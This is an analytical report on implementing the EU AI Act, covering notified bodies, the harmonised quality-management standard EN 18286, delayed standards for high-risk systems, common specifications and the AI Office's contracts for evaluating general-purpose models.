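Safety-related AI in machinery followed the same route as the melanoma software until machinery moved to its own regulation. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. The product codes in Annex XIV start at 0102 because the machinery law used to be first on the list.

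Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. Their example is a forklift whose AI brake doesn't recognise a person and leaves no record of why it failed. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

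They are right that nobody knows exactly what the new requirements will be. But their description of a two-year "limbo" overstates the immediate loss, because the AI Act's rules for machinery wouldn't have applied before August 2028 either. The serious risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker rules. The Machinery Regulation does have an advantage over many other product laws. Jacobs and colleagues note that it requires a third party to assess machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, whereas many of the others don't single out AI at all.

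Medical devices could be the next products taken out of the AI Act. The Commission proposed a reform of medical-device law in December 2025, and in September 2026 TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that it would have this effect. The association represents German testing companies, which sell audits and so have an interest in keeping them compulsory. On 3 December, Parliament's public health committee approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

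After the committee's vote, the full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the reform, so the melanoma software remains under the AI Act for now. Its manufacturer should keep preparing, because most of the evidence it needs (representative images, error rates by skin colour, a record of each model version) would be useful under either law. The uncertainty is worse for auditors, because a body that spends a year getting the AIP 0111 designation may find that it no longer needs it.

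### When the AI Office arranges the audit

Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the outside audit, before sale, of high-risk systems that it supervises and that need a notified body under Article 43. Most of these will be biometric systems, since products such as medical devices generally remain with national authorities. One example is an emotion-recognition tool that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model. Another is a system that a very large social network uses to sort people in photographs by ethnicity, if the law allows that use.

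In these cases the provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a designated notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can remove it immediately if it does the job badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

This arrangement addresses part of a common complaint about notified bodies. Scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act for entrusting audits to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they check. If companies choose their auditors, a lenient auditor may get more work. Under this arrangement the provider still pays, but the Commission can choose a stricter body or dismiss a lax one. The legislators could have used the same model for the stadium firm, but the Commission would have needed many more staff.

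The new rule in Article 75(1e) may conflict with the rule for police systems in Article 43(1). If an AI company builds face recognition on its own general-purpose model and sells it to the police, Article 43(1) makes the national market surveillance authority the auditor, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and requires it to use a designated notified body. The amendments don't specify which rule takes priority, so the company should ask both authorities before it prepares an application.

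### Are there enough auditors?

There appears to be no published total of the bodies designated under the Act so far. The Commission must keep a public list showing what each body may audit, according to DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024). Providers should check that list for the codes they need before approaching a body, because one that is well known for auditing medical devices or lifts may not be authorised to audit face recognition.

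Part of the problem is that a body can't be designated until its country has an authority to designate it. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026) listed only six member states that had fully or substantially designated their authorities by April: Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta. Three more were close, and the other 18, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were further behind. The tracker is anonymous and several months old, so these numbers are a rough guide at best. But delays in appointing national authorities were also one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate auditors of medical AI.

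In October 2025, Team-NB, the European association of the notified bodies that audit medical devices, warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, so the warning isn't neutral evidence. It also predates the amendments, which postponed the rules and gave existing bodies their temporary route.

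Those changes help medical devices much more than biometrics. Hospitals' suppliers can use bodies that have audited medical software for years, though these bodies need to add AI expertise. Face recognition has no such group of bodies under EU product law, and its rules start eight months earlier. The temporary route covers only products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, so a body auditing a stadium's face recognition system needs a full designation from the start. The Commission has planned guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies, according to an EU document on IPEX, but guidelines won't increase the number of people who know both biometrics and auditing.

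A shortage of auditors wouldn't excuse the stadium firm, because Article 43, unlike the Code of Practice, has no exemption for a company that has searched and found nobody qualified. Under Article 46, a national authority can let a system onto the market temporarily while its assessment continues, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives and health, and a long wait for an auditor is unlikely to count as one.

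The firm can legally avoid the queue by selling its first system before 2 December 2027 and not changing the design afterwards. This option becomes more attractive as the shortage of auditors worsens, so the shortage could lead to more unaudited face recognition on the market.

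## The first harmonised standard, EN 18286

The recruitment company and the stadium firm must both have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. The article covers how a company works, including who approves a release, how staff test a new version and where they keep the results. EN 18286 is the European standard for such a system. It is the first standard CEN and CENELEC have finished for the AI Act, and the only one the Commission has cited in the Official Journal.

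### What Article 17 requires

Providers of high-risk systems must document their quality management system in written policies, procedures and instructions covering at least 13 subjects. The Act gives little detail on most of them. For example, it requires providers to have procedures for testing before, during and after development and to state how often they will test, but it doesn't set a minimum frequency.

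CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025; "pr" marks a draft) turns the list into numbered clauses. The table matches the list's items to the clauses by subject.

| Subject in Article 17 | Where the draft covers it |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act, including changes to the system | 4.4 and 9.3 |
| Design, and quality control during development | 8.3 |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 |
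| Standards and other technical specifications | 4.4 and Annex B |
| Data management | 8.5 |
| Risk management | 8.1 |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| Serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
| Record-keeping | 4.5 |
| Resources, including security of supply | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.3 |

The draft also has clauses on staff competence and environmental sustainability, which aren't on Article 17's list.

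In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means meeting the legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, it includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, recruiters' satisfaction with a tool that ranks applicants quickly doesn't count as quality.

Article 17 allows a provider to implement its quality management system in proportion to its size. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft has no separate rules for small companies, though its drafters tried to avoid requirements that wouldn't suit small companies. A company that already has a quality system can add to it, as the maker of the melanoma software might do with its system under ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

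### From draft to Official Journal

The EN 18286 project began in October 2024, after the Commission asked for standards to support the Act. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National standards bodies could vote and comment, while partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC, could comment.

Sources disagree about when the standard was approved. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, and the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker, gives 12 July as the adoption date, which may refer to a later formal step. June is the better date for the approval because it comes from the organisations that held the vote.

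BSI, the British standards body, announced the standard's publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft gave a date about six months later, 31 January 2027.

Publication alone gave the standard no special legal effect. The European Commission cites a finished standard only if its review finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't announce the citation until 19 October, so some accounts may give a later date.

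### Three clauses and the evidence for them

The final text is on sale, but the wording discussed here comes from the October 2025 draft and may have changed after comments from the enquiry. The scope has changed. The draft was for organisations that provide AI systems in general, whereas CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the published version as primarily for those that provide high-risk systems.

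Clause 4.4 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance. The strategy must cover the quality system itself, the requirements for the product, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and data management. For each product requirement, such as human oversight or accuracy, the provider must choose one or more of these approaches:

- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal;
- common specifications adopted by the Commission;
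- other standards;
- other technical specifications or solutions, including the provider's own.

The draft's example of the last approach is a maker of fall detectors that develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment.

A good strategy for the recruitment tool would go through the requirements one by one. For accuracy, the company might choose its own method, comparing the tool with experienced recruiters, and explain why that meets Article 15. An auditor could pick any requirement and ask how the company's chosen method meets it. She should reject a strategy that only promises to "follow the applicable standards", because most of them aren't finished.

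Clause 8.4 covers testing, which the draft divides into verification and validation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation also checks that those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. For example, a laboratory with a reliable method for measuring nitrogen in water would have to validate the method before using it on human blood serum.

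The stadium firm could verify that its system achieves the specified false match rate. If it then offered much longer watchlists, the system would still meet the specification, but the many false alerts would show that the specification was wrong for the job.

To satisfy this clause, the firm should be able to produce:

- a test procedure that lists the test cases in order, with any set-up they need;
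- the raw results, and a record of who accepted them;
- its reasons for thinking each threshold suits the intended purpose;
- a schedule of tests, with proof that staff kept to it.

Good results show that the product once passed some tests, but not that the firm would notice if the next version failed.

Verification can rely on test results, document reviews or repeating a calculation another way. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests consulting the people affected, testing in real-world conditions, asking a team of independent experts from several fields, or consulting the public bodies that protect those rights. For example, the recruitment company could ask an equality body to look at its plan for testing career breaks. These suggestions appear in a note to a definition, so an auditor shouldn't fail a company merely for leaving one out.

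Clause 4.5 covers "documented information", meaning information the company controls and maintains. It can be in any format, so a well-run code repository could serve as well as a printed manual. It includes descriptions of the quality system, the documents staff work from, and evidence of results.

The word "control" matters most here. An auditor might pick a bias test from eight months ago and ask for the procedure that applied that day, the exact model version, and the name of whoever approved any changes since. If someone has overwritten the old procedure, the company can't show that the test followed it.

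Clause 4.1 of the draft requires the provider to document every procedure the quality system needs, and Article 17 also requires written procedures. A company with 60 employees must therefore write down how it tests its software, even if all of them already know. A small company could miss this because the draft's general definition of a procedure includes unwritten ones.

### What a company can be presumed to have done

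A harmonised standard's Annex ZA lists the legal provisions the standard covers, and these determine how far the presumption of conformity extends. In EN 18286, the annex reportedly lists only Article 17(1), which sets out the 13 subjects, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The rules on what the documentation must contain and show come later in Article 11, so the presumption would not cover them.

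The standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the requirements for risk management in Article 9, data in Article 10, or the properties in Articles 12 to 15, such as human oversight and accuracy. The quality system must include procedures for several of these, but having a procedure does not ensure a good result.

If the recruitment company follows EN 18286, the presumption covers its testing procedures. The company could follow every clause, keep excellent records of its tests and still sell an unfair tool, so it would also have to show that the gap in shortlisting rates is acceptable, that the test data represent real applicants and that the tool agrees with recruiters often enough.

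Those records would still be useful. With a dated plan, the raw data and the right model version, an authority could find the unfairness much faster than it could from a declaration and a few averages. A process standard also makes it harder for a company to run a test five times and keep only the best result. It is a good place to start because it makes other evidence more trustworthy, but it isn't enough on its own.

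Even the presumption for Article 17 isn't entirely certain. In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes the Article 40 presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 11 but not Article 17. Adam Leon Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer such a presumption. Authorities will probably accept that it does, because the Commission has now cited a standard whose main purpose is to support Article 17, but the Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

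The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, which remove the presumption for particular parts of it. Digital Policy Alert lists no restriction on EN 18286, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. A provider should therefore check the entry in the decision itself before relying on a clause.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have the same effect

A company may already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. This certification creates no presumption of conformity, because the Commission hasn't cited the standard in the Official Journal.

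EU rules let the European standards bodies adopt or adapt existing standards, so they could have adopted the international one, ISO/IEC 42001. But according to Adam Leon Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the final Act. JTC 21 wrote a European standard instead.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, but Smith explains that a harmonised standard can't leave the provider that kind of arbitrary choice. This makes sense for a standard with legal effect, because otherwise a company could leave out an inconvenient control and still claim the presumption of conformity. Clause 4.4 of EN 18286 does offer a choice of methods, but the chosen method must meet the legal requirement.

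The recruitment company could probably reuse the training records and much of the document control from its certification work. The draft has an annex showing how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and notes to help companies that already use that standard. The company would still have to fill the gaps, such as procedures for reporting serious incidents under the Act.

The presumption comes from following EN 18286, whether or not a private certifier has checked, so a certificate wouldn't create it either. A certificate may help persuade an authority that the company follows the standard, but it doesn't replace the notified body's audit where the Act requires one.

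### What consumer and industry bodies make of it

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first building blocks, to be used with standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects. This is more reasonable than the article's claim that the standard "changes everything".

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped develop the standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. According to an account of its work in CEN-CENELEC's newsletter, consumers will get "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That is reasonable if it means companies will have to look for such problems systematically. But a tool from a company that follows EN 18286 has not necessarily passed a fairness test, because the standard sets no required level of fairness.

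BSI is more measured, presenting the standard as a practical basis for assigning responsibilities and documenting processes, and as a complement to standards on accuracy, data and other subjects. BSI sells certification, so it benefits when companies adopt such standards. ANEC helped to write the standard and CEN-CENELEC published it, so none of the three is neutral. Better evidence will come when authorities and notified bodies start to use the standard, which for most providers won't happen before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

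The way such standards are developed is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns AI standards generally, but EN 18286 shows why it matters. Since October, a company's position in a legal dispute can depend on this text, which specialists negotiated in committee and readers normally have to buy.

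## Standards for high-risk systems that are still unfinished

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers only one of them, quality management. JTC 21 is still working on the other nine, which include accuracy, data and human oversight.

National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft during an "enquiry". The draft numbers below come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg. Most of the stages and dates come from catalogue entries such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* and *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body.

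| Subject | Draft | Article | Stage reached | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Open |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Draft in German catalogue, dated November 2026 | Open |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Enquiry since 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
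| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | Draft in German catalogue, dated January 2027 | Open |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | Draft in German catalogue, dated September 2026 | Open |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026; no draft listed | Open |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026; no draft listed | Open |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
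| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development | Open |

The forecast dates are rough. The risk management and logging drafts went to enquiry about 15 months after their due date of February 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows an eight-month delay for the cybersecurity draft. But EN 18286 came out six months early.

The date for the risk management standard looks optimistic. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed only on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took six months from the end of its enquiry to publication, and almost three more months passed before the Commission's citation took effect. At that pace, companies could rely on the risk management standard from about August 2027, four months before the rules for recruitment tools start.

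Accuracy and robustness are furthest behind, and they are the properties a tester most needs help with. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a single draft covering both was about to go to the Commission in February 2026. By August, accuracy and robustness were two new projects, and the entries at DIN don't explain the split. EN 18286 took 21 months from the start of the project to publication. At that pace, these two would be published in May 2028. They may well be faster, since the committee already has the earlier text, but a finished standard by December 2027 is far from certain.

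The stadium firm should therefore plan for an outside audit, since it can't assess itself without complete standards or common specifications.

Anyone buying the drafts should also check the contents, because DIN still lists Part 2 of the 18229 series under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms the description.

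### No pass marks so far

Testers probably won't find a standard that sets how large a gap in shortlisting rates is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its roughly three pages on testing cover the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and how to monitor and report tests. One annex gives examples of hazards, and another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

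Under this draft, the recruitment company would have to decide what gap it can accept, justify that decision with recorded evidence and then test against that gap.

The sentence about risk levels comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It works reasonably well there because the maker of the melanoma software can look at decades of clinical data and at what auditors have accepted before. The recruitment company has little of either, so it has much more freedom under the same sentence.

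According to CEN, the draft standard on bias defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias from data or design choices. A tester can expect it to name some ways to measure bias, but the published scope doesn't mention a limit on how much bias is allowed. The standard also covers only bias that the provider and deployer don't want, according to their specification of the system. If a company specified that career breaks should lower an applicant's score, it might argue that the resulting gap in scores falls outside the standard, but equality law would still apply.

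The data quality draft is more concrete. ETUC reports that the draft defines metrics and a method for assessing whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct.

For accuracy and robustness, the best guide for now is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, with "statistical accuracy" as only one possible metric. The standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. It has to name metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified", so JTC 21 could meet the request without setting any figures. On robustness, the request requires only that the standard cover everything in Article 15(4).

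Two related projects on how to evaluate computer vision and language-processing systems may offer more specific help. The vision project would suit the stadium firm, and the language project would suit a tool that reads CVs. ETUC says the language draft covers quantitative metrics and sets requirements for implementing them.

The logging draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is the most practical of those in enquiry. It ties logging requirements to the harm a system could do. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. A rejected job applicant might learn only a year later that a hiring tool had ranked her unfairly. If a lost job counts as irreversible harm, the six-month minimum in Article 19 would be too short for this tool's logs.

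### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, with a deadline of April 2025. The final text appeared in July 2024, which left the committee about nine months to adapt its drafts. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", and by April 2025 they expected the work to run into 2026, according to Euronews (2025).

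On 23 June 2025, the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, as they had suggested they would.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. Normally a draft goes through the enquiry, the committee deals with the comments, and national bodies then hold a formal vote. Under the new rule, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Small groups also took over some of the drafting, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call the change exceptional and temporary.

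The shortcut didn't help EN 18286 because its draft failed the enquiry. ETUC reports that too few national members voted for the draft, that those who did represented too little of the population, and that it received 1,288 comments. The committee had to work through the comments, and the formal vote still took place.

That failure shows that the enquiry can still stop a weak draft. The risk is that a draft passes with known faults that the committee has put off fixing until the next edition, and a company that follows it could then get a presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard, or cite it with restrictions, but after waiting so long it would be under pressure to cite it without restrictions.

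The Commission's current request expires on 28 February 2027. Of the three drafts with a forecast date, only the one on cybersecurity is due before then. A harmonised standard is by definition based on a Commission request, so the Commission will almost certainly have to extend the current request or replace it again.

### Why the standards are late

In slides for the Council of the EU, JTC 21 explained the delay by saying that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, and that consensus takes time. It also asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. This suggests that many of the comments it was getting were poor or did not reflect a national consensus. The committee also needed more specialists. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* is a public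 appeal for experts on accuracy and robustness.

The Commission agrees that the subject is "technically complex and novel". But at a meeting in November 2025 it stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

In 2024 the committee declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), so it had to write more from scratch. There was good reason to be careful about international texts, because ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to other people. The Commission's request allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if those are compatible with the Act's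 purpose and approach.

*Making digital regulation work* (Jäck, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) puts a "critical timeline" first among the problems with the standard-setting process. Jäck works for a venture capital firm's institute and Ebel for an AI certification company, so both have professional reasons to care about how soon companies get clear rules.

The timetable explains the first missed deadline well, because nobody can finish a technical specification of a law that legislators are still rewriting. It poorly explains why work on accuracy and robustness went back to the project stage two years after the law was final.

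### How late standards moved the law

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for systems in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. Amendments to the Act postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council give the late standards as one reason for the amendments, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. They say these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

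In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. This makes planning easier, but the rules will start whether or not the standards exist, unless legislators amend the Act again.

### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. It must first have asked for standards. Then at least one of these must be true:

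- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards are late;
- they don't deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- they don't comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard for the relevant requirements, with none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, whose members come from industry, academia and civil society.

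A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. But a provider that doesn't use the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas a provider that doesn't use a standard only has to show that it meets the Act. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

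The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any plan to write common specifications for high-risk systems. It could make a decent legal case for writing them on accuracy and robustness, because the deadline passed in August 2025 and there is no sign of a draft. The case is weaker for risk management, where a standard may be only months away.

The Commission is understandably reluctant to write its own specifications, because it would need the same scarce experts as JTC 21, and a rival text might make the people working there question whether to continue. But specifications also take time to write. If the Commission waits until late 2027 to see whether the accuracy standard arrives, its specifications will come too late to help anyone who has to comply that December.

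### Should a standards committee decide questions of rights?

Engineers can settle technical questions such as how to encrypt a log file, but critics don't think a committee with many industry experts should decide how much unfairness an applicant must put up with. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies under the Act, argues that standardisation is limited by feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

 

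In slides for a CEN-CENELEC seminar, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) says that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part in standard-setting. The 34 national members cast the votes, and the confederation doesn't have an expert to send to each of them. It can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but says this right has "limited teeth".

Outsiders also struggle to find out who is drafting the standards. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which is drafting the risk management standard. The Commission's services took until 28 August to reply, according to documents published by the European Ombudsman. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint was the background to the Ombudsman's request for more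 transparency in November 2026.

Public access to the drafts is limited, since the German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its request for the AI standards that people may ask for access to them. This helps people read finished standards, but by then they can no longer influence the text.

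Defenders of this way of setting standards can reply that companies' engineers know how AI products fail and that legislators can't write test methods. The Commission also checks every standard before citing it, and it has told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to report on how they involve civil society. Following a standard is voluntary, and a court can still find that an AI system that follows one is discriminatory.

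The risk management draft complicates both positions because it leaves each provider to decide how much interference with people's rights is acceptable. Critics who fear that a committee will set the limit should worry at least as much about companies setting their own. Involving more consumer and union experts would help only if the committee were willing to write limits into the text, or if authorities were strict about the limits companies choose.

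The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, wants standards to remain technical tools that don't regulate workers' rights or working conditions. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* also calls for an assessment of each standardisation request before the Commission issues it, and for funding to help unions, small firms and civil society take part. The funding is probably the most useful of these ideas. Technical and social questions are hard to separate for a recruitment tool, where the choice of a bias metric partly decides who gets an interview.

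### Did the postponement help?

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk, welcomed the extra time. Without the delay, the rules for Annex III would have started in August 2026, nine days after BSI announced the first standard's publication and more than two months before the Commission's citation of it took effect. Companies would have had to invent their own methods and might have had to replace them a year later.

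Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. In her view, the underlying problem is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't fix. That criticism is fair as far as the requirements go, since Articles 9 to 15 require much the same as before. But the standards needed more time, and she would presumably have objected even more if the requirements had applied before the standards were ready.

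People assessed by these systems, such as applicants, must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, and some will wait longer because older tools are exempt. The European Parliament and Council say the amendments don't reduce the level of protection. That is true of the requirements themselves, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the larger number of systems that will never have to meet them.

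Whether the delay was justified depends on how JTC 21 uses the extra time. As of early December 2026, the results are mixed. Several drafts are in enquiry, but work on accuracy and robustness has started over.

### What a tester can use in the meantime

International standards and European technical reports already cover some of the same ground:

| Task | Published document |
|---|---|
| Checking data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series; CEN/CLC/TR 18115 |
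| Treating bias in classification and regression | ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
| Assessing the robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029 series |
| Describing a system's transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Planning a conformity assessment | CEN/CLC/TR 17894 |

ISO/IEC TS 12791 fits the recruitment tool fairly well, because predicting a score from 0 to 100 is a regression task. The report on conformity assessment, listed in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, covers how to assess a system and find gaps in its compliance. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how its standards fit together, which will contain no requirements, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

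None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity, so the company still has to persuade an authority that its method was sound, but they make that easier. Article 8 says high-risk systems must meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Commission's request describes as what the field accepts as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. A published international standard is decent evidence of accepted practice. A method the tester devised herself can be just as good, but she will need to justify it at greater length in the technical file.

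The drafts carry less weight because they can change without notice, but they are still worth reading for their structure. A tester who organises her risk file under the headings of prEN 18228 will have less to rewrite if the final version keeps them.

An "EN" number doesn't by itself show that a standard has legal effect under the Act. EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, is a published European standard, but the Commission hasn't cited it for the Act. CEN and CENELEC also plan to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC notes that it isn't meant to become a harmonised standard. Readers can check in the Official Journal whether the Commission has cited a standard.

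The tester should keep her raw data as well as her results. If the bias standard eventually prescribes a different measure, she can then recalculate the old results in an afternoon and check whether the tool would still have met the company's own limit.

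## Evaluation methods for general-purpose models, where no standard exists

The standards JTC 21 is still writing are all for high-risk systems. Nobody is writing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, because the Commission hasn't asked for one. In October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers found no such request, and the Commission appears not to have made one by early December.

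Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols", but no standard exists yet. The most workable reading is that the company with the 400-billion-parameter model must test it by a written procedure that others could repeat, and must be able to show that specialists accept the procedure. The Code's requirements for evaluations help with making the procedure repeatable, but they help less with showing that specialists accept it, because specialists still disagree about a lot.

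The Commission isn't obviously breaking the law by waiting to request standards. Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) requires it to request them "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for the duties on general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code first and learn from how companies applied it. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

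That date is plausible. EN 18286 took two years from the start of the project to the day companies could rely on it. At that speed, a standard requested in January 2027 would take effect in early 2029. Most committees would also find it harder to agree on how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge than on how to keep records.

### The tests the AI Office is buying

In 2025 the AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It split the work into six contracts, or lots. FAR.AI Staff (2026) announced in February that their nonprofit would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group published *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) four days later. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting company,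 announced on 5 November that it would lead a consortium on cyber risk. The consortium's tasks match the lot on cyber offence.

The amounts are the budgets in the tender, so the contract prices may be lower.

| Lot | Budget | Contractors named in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, the French testing laboratory LNE |
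| Loss of control | €1.8 million | None |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | None |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* describes similar work for the first five contracts. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a model of each risk, with scenarios and thresholds. They fit existing public tests into that framework and build new tests. They write a reference procedure for assessing the risk and a template for reporting the results. On request, they carry out more complex evaluations, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. The sixth contract pays for the software, cloud support and methods to test models that act as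 agents.

The thresholds may matter most. The company in the earlier example set its own limit at 15% of hacking tasks, and its model scored 12%. If the AI Office's contractors settle on 10%, the model would exceed a limit the company had never seen. The contractors' limit would have no legal force, but an official who has it will want to know why the company's is higher.

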